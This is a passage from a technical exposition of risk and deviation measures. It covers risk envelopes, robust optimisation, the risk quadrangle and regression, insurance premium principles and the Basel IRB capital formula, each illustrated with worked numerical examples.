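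The original paper assumes continuous distributions, under which the penalty is always positive. Subadditivity still fails under this assumption, because adding a tiny amount of continuous noise to each copy would barely change these numbers. The proof goes wrong when it replaces the CVaR of the sum with the sum of the CVaRs. The CVaR of the sum is smaller, so the excess over it is larger, which is the opposite of the inequality the proof needs.

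The complete measure is still coherent. Pooling X and Y gives a CVaR that is lower than the sum of their separate CVaRs by an amount s. The pooled loss exceeds this CVaR by at most s more than the two separate excesses combined, so the penalty rises by at most s. Because the penalty's weight is at most 1, the drop in CVaR is at least as large as the increase it has to offset. For the two copies of H, pooling lowers CVaR by 9 and raises the penalty by 0.9. The penalty is also at most sup X minus the CVaR, so the measure never exceeds the worst case and is therefore monotone.

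## The same pair as a worst case over probabilities

CVaR, the worst case and the mean plus standard deviation look like unrelated formulas. But each is also an expected loss, calculated with the least favourable weights from some set. For a closed, positively homogeneous pair,

R(X) = the largest value of E[XQ] over all Q in a set 𝒬

D(X) = that value minus E[X]

Here Q is a random variable with mean 1 that reweights the reference probabilities. If a flood has probability 0.1 and Q is 5 when it happens, its new probability is 0.5. R is then the worst expected loss over the alternatives in 𝒬, and D is how much worse that is than the expected loss under the reference probability. The set 𝒬 is closed and convex, and its name is the risk envelope. (Where no Q reaches the largest value, R is the least upper bound.)

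The formula relies on the fact that a closed, convex, positively homogeneous function is, at each point, the supremum of the linear functions that never exceed it. For example, |x| is the larger of x and −x. For losses with finite E[X²], every continuous linear function has the form E[XQ]. So, as Grechuk and colleagues write, we can recover the envelope from R by collecting every Q for which E[XQ] ≤ R(X) for all X.

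The condition R(c) = c forces each Q to have mean 1, because cE[Q] ≤ c must hold for positive and negative c alike. For CVaR at level α, the envelope consists of all Q with mean 1 and

0 ≤ Q ≤ 1/(1 − α)

At level 0.8 the cap is 5, so no event can become more than five times as likely as it was. We make the hazard H (a loss of 10 with probability 0.1) as bad as possible by putting the full weight of 5 on the loss. Its probability rises to 0.5, and the weight on the harmless outcome falls to 5/9. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is the CVaR of H, and subtracting the mean of 1 gives the CVaR deviation of 4. The worst Q isn't unique, because we could also put weight 5 on the loss and on another tenth of the probability, and 0 on everything else. The expected loss under that Q is the average over the worst fifth of outcomes, which is also 5.

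The next table lists three envelopes and the range of probabilities each allows for an event with reference probability 0.1, such as the loss in H or the win in the free lottery ticket T.

| Risk measure | Allowed weights Q, with mean 1 | Range for the event | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.8 | 0 ≤ Q ≤ 5 | 0 to 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Worst case | all Q ≥ 0 | 0 to 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Mean plus standard deviation | standard deviation of Q at most 1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 4 | 2 |

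Rockafellar's 2010 slides describe coherence as "customized" worst-case analysis. The ordinary worst case allows every reweighting, and other coherent measures allow fewer.

### Aversity means surrounding the reference probability

The reference probability corresponds to the constant weight Q = 1. If R(X) is never below E[X], then Q = 1 is in the envelope. Aversity also requires that, for every uncertain X, the envelope contain some Q with E[XQ] > E[X].

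If flood and no flood are the only possibilities, an envelope is an interval of flood probabilities. The interval must contain a probability above 0.1 for R(H) to exceed E[H], and one below 0.1 for R(−H) to exceed E[−H], so R is averse exactly when 0.1 lies strictly inside the interval. The mean is not averse because its interval is the single point 0.1, and neither is the mean under a forecaster's probability of 0.05, whose interval does not contain 0.1.

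With more outcomes, the condition involves hyperplanes, which are flat surfaces that cut a space in two. Grechuk and colleagues require the envelope to have members on both sides of every closed hyperplane through Q = 1, except the one on which all weights have mean 1.

For the rule that averages the worst losses in wet and dry years, the set contains Q = 1 but doesn't surround it. The weights in the set can shift probability within the wet years or within the dry years, but they can't change how likely a wet year is. A loss that depends only on whether the year is wet therefore has the same expectation under every Q in the set, so its deviation is zero.

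### Negative probabilities

Because Q has mean 1, the difference E[XQ] − E[X] is the covariance of X and Q. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so if we limit the standard deviation of Q to 1, the largest possible difference is σ(X). The weights that reach it are

Q = 1 + (X − E[X]) / σ(X)

For H, the weights are 4 on the loss and 2/3 on the harmless outcome. The probability of the loss becomes 0.4 and the expected loss becomes 4. For T, the weights are −2 on winning and 4/3 on not winning. The "probabilities" become −0.2 for winning and 1.2 for not winning. These add up to 1, and they turn a prize of 10 into an expected loss of −0.2 × (−10) = 2.

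In the dual formula, monotonicity fails when an outcome has negative weight, because improving that outcome raises the calculated loss. If every Q in the envelope is nonnegative and X never exceeds Y, then E[XQ] ≤ E[YQ] for each Q, so R(X) ≤ R(Y). Conversely, if some Q is negative on an event of positive probability, a prize paid only on that event has positive risk. Range dominance, which is equivalent to monotonicity, therefore holds exactly when Q ≥ 0 throughout the envelope.

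The envelope also determines how far we can safely scale a deviation measure. Replacing D by λD moves each Q to 1 + λ(Q − 1), which scales the envelope around the reference probability. The largest safe λ is the one at which the lowest weights reach zero. For the mean absolute deviation, weights can come arbitrarily close to −1, so the largest safe λ is 1/2. For CVaR deviation, the lowest weight is already 0, so the largest safe λ is 1. At half the CVaR deviation, no weight is below 0.5, which is why a larger prize always improves the result under that criterion.

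With n equally likely states, the nearest Q with a zero weight has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is the safe multiple of the standard deviation found earlier. As n grows, this distance shrinks to zero, so any ball of fixed positive radius around Q = 1 eventually contains a Q with negative weights.

One repair is to keep the limit on the standard deviation of Q but discard every Q that is negative anywhere. H still gets 4, because its worst weights were already positive. For T, the worst remaining choice is 0 on winning and 10/9 on not winning, so its risk falls from 2 to 0. The result is a coherent measure, the second-order superquantile, which Grechuk and colleagues trace to Krokhmal (2007):

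R(X) = the smallest value of C + √(2E[(max{0, X − C})²]) over all constants C

Nendel, Riedel and Schmeck's largest monotone part also gave the values 4 and 0 for a premium of the mean plus one standard deviation, because the largest monotone part of such a premium is what remains after we discard the negative weights. Their result about the average distance from the median follows in the same way. A premium of the mean plus θ times that distance has weights between 1 − θ and 1 + θ. If θ is at least 1, discarding the negative weights leaves 0 ≤ Q ≤ 1 + θ, which is the envelope of CVaR at level θ/(1 + θ).

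### Penalties for convex pairs

Variance and the log-exponential deviation are convex but not positively homogeneous, so no fixed set of weights can represent them. A penalty J(Q) takes the place of the set:

R(X) = the largest value of E[XQ] − J(Q)

D(X) = that value minus E[X]

The penalty J is zero at Q = 1, never negative, and infinite unless Q has mean 1. An envelope corresponds to the special case where J is 0 inside the set and infinite outside it. For aversity, the weights with a finite penalty must again include alternatives on every side of Q = 1.

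For the log-exponential measure, log E[exp(X)], the penalty is E[Q log Q], the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, of the alternative probability from the reference one. For H, the alternative that maximizes expected loss minus penalty raises the probability of the loss from 0.1 to 0.9996. The expected loss is then 9.996 and the penalty is 2.298, so the difference is 7.70, as before. If the loss is 1 instead of 10, the probability rises only to 0.23. The worst alternative becomes more extreme as the loss grows, whereas under a positively homogeneous measure the worst weights for X are also the worst weights for 10X.

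For the mean plus variance, the penalty is a quarter of the variance of Q, and the worst weights are

Q = 1 + 2(X − E[X])

T's weights are −17 for winning and 3 for not winning. They give an expected loss of 17, and subtracting the penalty of 9 leaves 8. Even H now has a negative weight, with 19 on the loss and −1 on the harmless outcome. The loss therefore has a "probability" of 1.9.

Maccheroni and others (2009) obtained their monotone mean-variance preferences by allowing only nonnegative weights in this penalised formula. With the same coefficient on the variance, T then gets −1/36, or about −0.03, and H gets 7.75. The repaired standard-deviation rule gave 0 and 4. T gets exactly 0 under that rule because the limit allows all the probability to be moved away from winning without a penalty. The penalised formula penalises every departure from Q = 1, so the ticket keeps a little of its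 value.

*Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* describes the monotone criterion as the "minimal modification" of Markowitz's that ranks better prospects correctly. For losses, it is the largest monotone criterion that never exceeds the mean plus variance. The paper finds the best portfolios over time under this criterion when asset returns are independent.

*Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out that the repair is only partial. If the worst-case probabilities give an event zero weight, a larger gain on that event makes no difference. A ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning a million gets the same −1/36 as T, as does any ticket with the same chance and a prize of at least 5/9. The paper proposes strictly monotone preferences instead. A 0.1 chance of a million should be worth more than the same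 chance of 5/9, so the objection seems right for anyone who uses the criterion to choose between gains, though it matters less for setting capital against losses.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Someone making a decision w with an uncertain loss X(w) could minimise the expected loss under the reference probability, or minimise the worst outcome. Distributionally robust optimisation is a compromise that minimises the worst expected loss over a specified set of alternative probabilities. When R is coherent, this is the same problem as minimising R(X(w)), so choosing the set is equivalent to choosing the risk measure.

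The set usually consists of every alternative within some distance of the reference probability. A φ-divergence measures this distance as E[φ(Q)], where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The choice of φ determines how much each departure from the reference adds to the distance, which matters most for rare losses. All four measures below require Q ≥ 0 and give T a risk of 0.

| Limit on Q | Risk measure | H | Loss of 100 with chance 0.01 |
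|---|---|---|---|
| Q at most 5 | CVaR at 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Average distance of Q from 1 at most 0.8 | 0.4 × worst case + 0.6 × CVaR at 0.4 | 5 | 41 |
| Variance of Q at most 1 | Second-order superquantile | 4 | 10.95 |
| E[Q log Q] at most log 5 | Entropic value-at-risk at 0.8 | 8.65 | 49.9 |

CVaR and the second measure, which comes from the total variation distance, give H the same value. But CVaR can multiply a probability by at most five, while total variation can add up to 0.4 to the probability of any event, however rare. The loss with a one per cent chance therefore gets a probability of 0.05 under CVaR and 0.41 under total variation.

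*Quantum Robustness via Sandwiched Rényi Divergences* (2026), which extends the same framework to quantum states, credits Breuer and Csiszár with the term "distribution model risk" for the worst expectation within a divergence limit. It also identifies the relative-entropy version with the model misspecification problem that Hansen and Sargent studied.

A limit on the divergence and a penalty on it lead to different risk measures, but we can convert one into the other. If R has penalty J, the measure with the limit J(Q) ≤ τ is

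R_τ(X) = the smallest value of tR(X/t) + tτ over all t > 0

Applying the formula to the mean plus variance gives the mean plus 2√τ standard deviations, and applying it to the log-exponential measure gives entropic value-at-risk. The formula is also useful in practice because it replaces a search for the worst probability with an ordinary minimisation over one extra number.

Recent work starts from divergences and derives risk measures from them. Building on Rockafellar's *Distributional robustness, stochastic divergences, and the quadrangle of risk* (2024), Grechuk and colleagues define a stochastic divergence as a closed, convex function of Q that is zero only at Q = 1. They also require that weights with finite divergence come arbitrarily close to every nonnegative Q with mean 1. They prove that limiting any such divergence to at most τ gives a coherent risk measure for every τ > 0. As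 τ grows from zero, R(X) rises from the mean towards the worst case, so D(X) rises from 0 towards sup X − E[X], the bound in range dominance. For CVaR, the divergence is the highest value of Q minus 1, and level α corresponds to τ = α/(1 − α), so level 0.8 gives τ = 4.

Peng, Malandii and Uryasev (2024), in *Risk Quadrangle and Robust Optimization Based on φ-Divergence*, extended the scheme to weights that may be negative. With φ(x) = (x − 1)² and a limit of β, they obtain the mean plus √β standard deviations. Minimising that quantity over portfolios, as in Markowitz's approach, then gives the same solutions as minimising the worst weighted loss. They interpret least squares regression and some classification methods in a similar way.

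They call this robust optimisation, and Grechuk and colleagues more cautiously call it "relaxed" robust optimisation. The caution is justified because the weights can be negative, and a ticket can't win with probability −0.2. But the stronger reading still holds for a particular portfolio if its loss never falls more than σ/√β below its mean, because the worst weights are then genuine probabilities.

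### Where the set comes from

The envelope comes from the chosen D, not from evidence, so it is not a list of the probabilities that someone considers plausible. CVaR at 0.8 allows a flood probability of anything from 0 to 0.5 when the reference is 0.1, whether that reference comes from a thousand years of records or from a guess. It allows the same range for the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn where one ball in ten is red, even though nobody doubts that probability.

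Law invariance makes the mismatch worse. Suppose a flood and a fire each cost 10 with probability 0.1, but the flood estimate is much better supported. A law-invariant measure must give both losses the same risk, so its envelope can't be narrow for floods and wide for fires. Reweighting also can't add an outcome that the reference model leaves out, since multiplying a probability of zero by Q still gives zero.

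We can instead derive the pair from evidence. If the records support flood probabilities from 0.05 to 0.2, the risk of H, its worst expected loss, is 2 and its deviation is 1. For −H, the risk is −0.5 and the deviation is 0.5. Both deviations are positive because the reference probability lies inside the range. If the records supported only probabilities from 0.12 to 0.2, −H would have a deviation of −0.2, a sign that we should revise the reference probability.

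Building the set as a neighbourhood of the data still requires an assumption. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) explains that distributionally robust learning assumes the distribution a model will be used on lies within a chosen distance of the distribution of the available data. The worst case over that neighbourhood bounds the true expected loss only if this assumption holds, and the data don't determine φ and τ.

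Caution about bad outcomes and doubt about probabilities can also require separate sets. Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, note that risk measures are highly sensitive to misspecified probabilities, and compose φ-divergences to build uncertainty sets for the risk measures themselves. If the flood's probability could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, the CVaR of H at level 0.8 ranges from 2.5 to 7.5. The highest value exceeds the reference mean of 1 by 6.5. Of this, 4 is the CVaR deviation at the reference probability and 2.5 comes from doubt about the probability.

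## Deviation as the smallest error around a constant

Suppose we replace an uncertain loss X with a single number C, for instance in a budget. The error is then X − C. Its root mean square is smallest when C is the mean of X, and that smallest value is the standard deviation of X. Minimizing a different measure of the error gives CVaR deviation.

The score is an error measure, a rule that says how far a random variable is from zero. We write it Err(X), to keep it apart from the mean E[X]. Rockafellar and Uryasev require a regular error measure to be closed and convex, zero when X is zero and positive otherwise. The sure loss S of 6 therefore has a positive error, although its deviation is zero. Adding the mean to an error gives a measure of regret:

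V(X) = Err(X) + E[X]

For a financial loss, Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Measures of Residual Risk with Connections to Regression, Risk Tracking, Surrogate Models*, interpret V(X) as the compensation that someone would demand for taking the loss on. Deviation and risk then come from two minimisations:

D(X) = the smallest value of Err(X − C) over all constants C

R(X) = the smallest value of C + V(X − C) over all constants C

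The same C is best in both, because

C + V(X − C) = C + Err(X − C) + E[X] − C = Err(X − C) + E[X]

and E[X] doesn't depend on C. The best C is the statistic of X, written S(X). Rockafellar and Uryasev call the whole arrangement of risk, deviation, regret and error, tied together by the statistic, the risk quadrangle.

The smallest error has the properties of a deviation measure. Adding a sure amount to X moves the best C by that amount and leaves X − C unchanged, so D is shift invariant. D(X) is positive unless X is constant, because Err(X − C) is zero only when X equals C. D is convex because, if we blend the best constants for X and Y in the same proportions as the losses, the error around the blended constant is at most the blend of the two errors. Showing that some C reaches the minimum takes more work. Rockafellar and Uryasev imposed an extra limit condition on error measures to prove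 this, and Rockafellar and Royset later proved it without that condition.

### Root mean square and the quantile error

For the root mean square, the calculation rests on an identity:

E[(X − C)²] = σ²(X) + (E[X] − C)²

The second term is zero at C = E[X], which leaves only the variance. For the hazard H (a loss of 10 with probability 0.1), the best constant is 1, the deviation is 3 and the risk is 3 + 1 = 4.

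Now let an outcome above C count four times as much as one below it. With X₊ = max{0, X} and X₋ = max{0, −X}, the error is

Err(X) = E[4X₊ + X₋]

*Biased Mean Quadrangle and Applications* (Malandii and Uryasev, 2026) discusses the newsvendor problem, where such weights arise. A shop that buys at 1 and sells at 5 forgoes a profit of 4 on each unit of unmet demand and loses 1 on each unsold unit. Its best order is the 0.8-quantile of demand.

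For H and any C between 0 and 10, the error of the remainder is

0.1 × 4(10 − C) + 0.9 × C = 4 + 0.5C

The error also rises as C falls below 0. The best constant is therefore 0, which is the 0.8-quantile of H, and the deviation is 4. The regret simplifies to V(X) = 5E[X₊], so the risk is 0 + 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. The deviation of 4 is the CVaR deviation of H at level 0.8, and the risk of 5 is its CVaR at the same level. At a general level α, the weight on outcomes above C is α/(1 − α), and the regret is E[X₊]/(1 − α).

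We can also think of C as money set aside today against a later loss. Each unit set aside against H costs 1 and lowers the expected shortfall in the fund by 0.1. At level 0.8, the regret multiplies that reduction by 5, so it is worth only 0.5 and the owner sets nothing aside. At level 0.95, the multiplier is 20, so the reduction is worth 2 and the owner sets aside the full 10. At level 0.9, the reduction is worth exactly 1 and every C from 0 to 10 is equally good, which is why Rockafellar and Uryasev keep the whole interval of quantiles.

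Other errors give other familiar pairs. All the values below are for H.

| Error measure | Best constant | Deviation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 1 (mean) | 3 | 4 |
| Average absolute value | 0 (median) | 1 | 2 |
| Quantile error at 0.8 | 0 (0.8-quantile) | 4 | 5 |
| Largest absolute value | 5 (centre of the range) | 5 | 6 |
| E[exp(X) − X − 1] | 7.70 (log-exponential risk) | 6.70 | 7.70 |

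Risk exceeds deviation by the mean, which is 1, in every row, even though the best constant varies from 0 to 7.70. This holds whatever the statistic is, because regret also exceeds error by the mean.

Subtracting the quantile from CVaR can fail in the same way as subtracting the median from the worst case. At level 0.95, H's CVaR and quantile are both 10, so the deviation would be zero.

### Computing CVaR by minimisation

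CVaR is an average over a tail, and the tail begins at a quantile. If a fund manager changes the portfolio, the quantile moves too, which makes CVaR look awkward to minimise. The regret formula avoids the difficulty. If X(w) is the loss from a portfolio w, the manager can minimise

C + E[max{0, X(w) − C}] / (1 − α)

over w and C together. A poor choice of C can only make this expression too large, never too small, so there is no danger of understating the risk along the way. At the solution, w has the lowest available CVaR and C is a value-at-risk of that portfolio.

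With 500 past trading days as equally likely scenarios and α = 0.95, the expression becomes C + (u₁ + … + u₅₀₀)/25. Each uᵢ must be at least 0 and at least the loss on day i minus C. If the losses and the restrictions on the portfolio weights are both linear in those weights, minimising the expression is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

Rockafellar and Uryasev published the CVaR formula in 2000. They later learned that Koenker and Bassett's work on quantile regression (1978) already contained the part about the best C, although the minimum value "got no attention" there. Their Regret Theorem extends the method to any regular risk measure that comes from a regret measure, including risk measures that appear in constraints. The difficulty of solving the resulting problem still depends on the regret measure and on how the losses vary with the decision.

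### Regression in two steps

Regression forecasts a variable Y from other variables by making the error of the remainder small. Let f be the part of the forecast that depends on the other variables, and C the intercept. Uryasev (2024), in *Risk Quadrangle and Applications*, derives the main result in one line:

smallest Err(Y − f − C) over f and C = smallest D(Y − f) over f

For any fixed f, the smallest error over all intercepts C is the deviation of Y − f. We can therefore choose f to minimise this deviation, and then set C to the statistic of Y − f. In least squares, the slope minimises the standard deviation of Y − f and the intercept is its mean. In quantile regression, the slope minimises the CVaR deviation and the intercept is a quantile of Y − f.

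Suppose half of all years are wet. Flood damage Y is either 10 or 0, and the probability that it is 10 is 0.1 in a dry year and 0.3 in a wet year. The forecast is C in a dry year and C + b in a wet year.

Subtracting b from the damage in wet years leaves a remainder whose standard deviation is smallest at b = 2. The mean of the remainder is then 1, so least squares forecasts 1 for dry years and 3 for wet years, which are the average damages. The CVaR deviation of the remainder at 0.8 is smallest at b = 10, where it equals 5.5. The 0.8-quantile of the remainder is then 0, so quantile regression forecasts 0 for dry years and 10 for wet years.

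In this example each method recovers its own statistic for each kind of year. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that this happens whenever the family of forecasts is flexible enough to contain the right answer and the error either is an average of penalties on individual outcomes or gives the same best fit as such an average.

*Risk Tuning with Generalized Linear Regression* proposes adapting the regression to the model that will use it. The flood example shows why this might be useful. The CVaR of Y at 0.8 is 10. Replacing Y with the least-squares forecasts would give a CVaR of 3, while the quantile forecasts give 10.

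The exact match here is a coincidence. In general, CVaR is subadditive, so the CVaR of the forecast plus the CVaR of the remainder is only an upper bound on the CVaR of Y. This bound is 3 + 7.5 = 10.5 for least squares and 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 for quantile regression, so the tuned regression has the looser bound in this example. Tuning minimises the deviation of the remainder, which doesn't necessarily minimise the bound.

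Rockafellar and Royset apply the same calculation to hedging. The slopes become the numbers of shares bought to offset a loss, the intercept becomes cash set aside, and each share costs its expected value. They call the lowest achievable risk the residual risk. For a normally distributed loss and one normally distributed share with correlation ρ, the best hedge multiplies the CVaR deviation by √(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.6, the hedge removes only a fifth of the deviation and leaves the mean loss unchanged.

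### One deviation, many errors

An error measure determines its deviation, but a deviation doesn't determine its error. For any deviation measure D and any λ > 0, we can define

Err(X) = D(X) + λ|E[X]|

Changing C does not change D(X − C), so the error is smallest when C is the mean, which makes the second term zero. The smallest error is then D(X). Grechuk and colleagues conclude that every subregular deviation measure belongs to infinitely many quadrangles. Rockafellar and Uryasev give the same construction and call its statistic a "pointless consequence", since it is the mean whichever D we start from.

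Applying it to CVaR deviation in the flood example changes the forecasts. The slope stays at 10 because it depends only on the deviation, but the intercept becomes −3, the mean of what remains after subtracting the slope term. The forecasts are now −3 for dry years and 7 for wet ones. They are right on average, but the dry-year forecast is impossible because damage can't be negative.

Choosing CVaR therefore determines how the forecast varies with the weather, up to ties, but not its overall level. Fixing the level also requires choosing what to estimate. The quantile error is the natural one to pair with CVaR for estimating a quantile, but choosing CVaR does not require estimating one.

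The statistic doesn't determine the deviation either. The mean is the best constant for the root mean square and also for its square, which has variance as its deviation. Expectiles provide a newer example. Kuzmenko, Malandii and Uryasev (2023), in *Expectile Risk Quadrangle and Applications*, study an error under which the expectile is both the statistic and the risk:

Err(X) = the larger of −E[X] and E[X₊]/K

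With K = 1, the best constant for H is 1.82 and the deviation is 0.82. The older way to estimate this expectile squares the remainder and weights outcomes above C by 2/3 and outcomes below it by 1/3. The best constant is again 1.82, but the deviation is 5.45, in squared units. The newer error has the practical advantage of reducing linear regression for expectiles to a linear programme.

### Estimating CVaR and other new statistics

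Estimating CVaR directly by regression is harder than estimating a quantile. No penalty on individual outcomes has an average that CVaR always minimises, a limitation that statisticians express by saying that CVaR is not elicitable. Rockafellar and Royset, with others, got around this in 2014 with an error that averages CVaRs over all levels β from 0 to 1:

Err(X) = (average of max{0, CVaR_β(X)}) / (1 − α) − E[X]

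At α = 0.8, the best constant for H is its CVaR, 5. The deviation is 7.47 and the risk is 8.47, so CVaR is now the statistic of a more cautious risk measure.

Grechuk and colleagues write that this "circumvents the non-elicitability issue". It does for a single distribution, but for regression their theorem assumes that Y is a linear function of the other variables plus noise that is independent of them. The flood example violates this assumption because damage varies more in wet years. The CVaR of the damage at 0.8 is 5 in dry years and 10 in wet ones, but minimising the new error gives a slope of 0 and a forecast of 10 for both. A reserve based on that forecast would be twice as large as needed in dry years.

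In the biased-mean quadrangle, the user chooses a margin x in units of loss instead of a probability level. The statistic is E[X] + x. For H with x = 2, the best constant is 3, which is also one of the 0.9-quantiles of H. Malandii and Uryasev prove that every solution of a biased-mean regression also solves a quantile regression at some level. A margin stated as a sum of money may be easier to discuss than a level of 0.97.

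With x = 0, the statistic is the mean and the error is the larger of E[X₊] and E[X₋]. Malandii and Uryasev present this as a way to do least squares by linear programming. Their proof also assumes independent noise. In the flood example, the method forecasts 0 for dry years and 4 for wet ones, while least squares gives the true averages of 1 and 3. The method is a reasonable alternative to least squares, but the two aren't interchangeable on data whose spread varies.

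The Vapnik error of support vector regression, which prompted the weaker, subregular axioms, has its own quadrangle. Malandii and Uryasev (2022), in *Support Vector Regression*, used it to show that the method estimates the average of two symmetric quantiles, such as the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles. Which pair it uses depends on the tolerance below which it ignores errors. If the noise is symmetric, this average equals the mean and the median. With skewed losses it can differ from both, so a user who expects support vector regression to forecast average damage may be estimating something else.

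## Insurance premiums and bank capital

Insurers and banks both split an uncertain loss into its mean and an excess over the mean, but they cover the two parts differently. An insurer charges the policyholder for both, through a premium R(X) equal to expected claims E[X] plus a loading D(X). A bank should meet its expected loan losses from interest income and provisions (money set aside in its accounts for bad loans), and its capital covers only the excess.

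### Three ways to load a premium

*Premium Calculation* (Denneberg, 1990) lists four requirements for a premium: the loading is never negative, the premium never exceeds the largest possible claim, adding a fixed amount to the claims raises the premium by that amount, and insuring a share of the damage costs that share of the full premium. The second requirement, which Denneberg calls "no ripoff", is range dominance again, since it limits the loading to sup X − E[X].

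Actuaries already knew the standard deviation and variance principles when Denneberg proposed the absolute deviation principle to replace the standard deviation principle. The insurer chooses the coefficient a > 0, which must not exceed 1 under the absolute deviation principle. The table gives premiums for the hazard H (a claim of 10 with probability 0.1) and for a much more likely claim of the same size.

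| Principle | Loading | H | Claim of 10 with chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | a × standard deviation | 1 + 3a | 9 + 3a |
| Variance | a × variance | 1 + 9a | 9 + 9a |
| Absolute deviation | a × average distance from the median | 1 + a | 9 + a |

Under the standard deviation principle, the premium for H exceeds 10 only if a is above 3, but the premium for the likely claim exceeds 10 once a is above 1/3. A customer would do better to put 10 in a drawer. (The likely claim is the free ticket T plus a sure loss of 10, so it has the same limit on a as T.)

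The variance principle also overcharges for large claims. If H cost w instead of 10, the premium would exceed w for every w above 10/a. *Risk Measure Alternative to the Variance* considers replacing the variance with the semivariance, which counts only claims above the mean. This raises the threshold for H only slightly, to about 11.1/a. (All these loadings pay for risk alone. Administrative costs and commissions come on top.)

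When a is at most 1, the premium under the absolute deviation principle never exceeds the largest possible claim, because the weights on the possible claims run from 1 − a to 1 + a and so are never negative.

### Sharing a claim and pooling policies

Denneberg's main argument for the new principle concerns reinsurance. Suppose claims are 15 with probability 0.1, 5 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The first insurer pays up to 5 and a reinsurer pays the rest, so the reinsurer's share is H.

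| Share | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Average distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Rest (H) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Whole claim | 2 | 4.58 | 21 | 2 |

Under the standard deviation principle, the two companies together need a loading of 5a, but a single insurer would need only 4.58a. The variance principle wrongly gives a lower loading for the two shares (13a) than for the whole claim (21a), although splitting the claim removes no risk. The absolute deviation principle gives 2a in both cases. Denneberg shows that premiums under this principle add up whenever neither company's share falls as the total claim rises, which is true of nearly all reinsurance contracts.

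The variance principle works better for independent policies. An insurer with 100 independent copies of H needs a loading of 900a on the pool and collects exactly that by charging 9a per policy. Bühlmann points out in *Premium Calculation from Top Down* that an insurer can therefore apply the same formula to the whole portfolio and to individual policies. The standard deviation principle would collect 300a from the policyholders for a pool that needs only 30a. Denneberg suggests using principles that are additive for independent risks to model market prices, and subadditive ones for decisions about a portfolio.

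The absolute deviation principle is weakest for rare catastrophes. If a claim has a probability of at most one half, its median is 0, and the premium is (1 + a) times the expected claim. A claim of 10,000 with probability 0.001 would cost at most 20 to insure, which is little compensation for an insurer that could go bankrupt paying the claim. Under the standard deviation principle with a = 1, the premium would be 326.

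Denneberg acknowledges that reinsurers in practice charge proportionally higher loadings for cover that starts at a higher level of claims. The Gini deviation reproduces this pattern, with a loading of 0.8a on the first 5 and 0.9a on H, but the loading never exceeds a times the expected claim.

### The capital formula for a bank loan

The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, sets standards that national authorities write into their own rules. Under its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year, and a formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement. The Committee explained the formula in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005).

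Two of the inputs are the probability of default (PD) and the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. The expected loss, as a share of the exposure, is PD × LGD. For a corporate loan with a PD of 1 per cent and an LGD of 45 per cent, it is 0.45 per cent.

To find the quantile, the Committee uses a model in which a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. Changes in asset value follow a normal distribution and depend partly on the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck. In a portfolio of very many small loans, individual luck averages out, and only the state of the economy leaves the total loss uncertain. The formula assumes an economy so bad that a worse one has a probability of only 0.1 per cent, and calculates the default probability in that economy:

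stressed PD = N[(G(PD) + √ρ × G(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)]

Here N is the standard normal distribution function, G is its inverse, and ρ measures how strongly the borrower's assets depend on the economy. Before an adjustment for maturity, capital as a share of exposure is

K = LGD × stressed PD − LGD × PD

The Committee sets ρ between 0.12 for the riskiest large companies and 0.24 for the safest. At a PD of 1 per cent it is 0.193. Then G(0.01) = −2.326 and G(0.999) = 3.090, so the number inside N is

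(−2.326 + 0.439 × 3.090) / 0.898 = −1.079

and the stressed PD is 14.0 per cent. The quantile loss is 45 per cent of that, or 6.31 per cent of the exposure. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.45 per cent leaves capital of 5.86 per cent.

Longer loans need more capital because a borrower's credit rating has more time to deteriorate. For a maturity of 2.5 years, the adjustment multiplies capital by 1.26, which gives 7.39 per cent. Multiplying this by 12.5, the reciprocal of the 8 per cent minimum capital ratio, converts it to the risk weight used in the rules. The result is 92.3 per cent, which matches the 92.32 per cent in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, a table from the Basel II rules.

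The table in the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* for the revised standards gives 82.06 per cent for the same PD and maturity, because it uses an LGD of 40 per cent and capital is proportional to LGD. According to the risk components chapter of the Committee's *IRB approach*, 40 per cent is now the standard LGD for unsecured senior loans to non-financial companies. For banks and other financial firms it is still 45 per cent.

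The formula subtracts somewhat more than the mean loss, because the LGD it uses to calculate expected loss must reflect a downturn, when collateral is worth less. If the probability of default is 1 per cent and the bank loses 35 per cent of its exposure on an average default but 45 per cent in a downturn, the mean loss is 0.35 per cent of the exposure, but the formula subtracts 0.45 per cent.

### Why the excess is not a deviation measure

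A quantile minus the mean can be negative, as it is for H at level 0.8, and it need not be subadditive. Both problems arise with the safest corporate loans that the rules recognise, which have a PD of 0.05 per cent. Suppose a bank has made one such loan of a million and would lose 450,000 in a default. The chance of no loss is 99.95 per cent, so the 99.9 per cent quantile is 0. The mean loss is 225, so the quantile minus the mean is −225.

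With three independent loans of this kind, the chance of no default is only 99.85 per cent. The quantile of the total loss rises to 450,000 and its excess over the expected loss to 449,325, while the excesses for the three loans taken separately add up to −675.

The IRB formula avoids both results because it treats every loan as a tiny part of a huge portfolio. Its capital requirement is positive at every PD that the rules allow for a loan not in default. In its model, the losses on all parts of the portfolio grow as the economy worsens, so their quantiles add up exactly, as Denneberg's premiums do for the two shares of a claim. The Committee chose the model for this property so that a loan's capital would not depend on the rest of the bank's portfolio. The formula therefore ignores concentration, which the Committee leaves to banks and their supervisors to handle separately.

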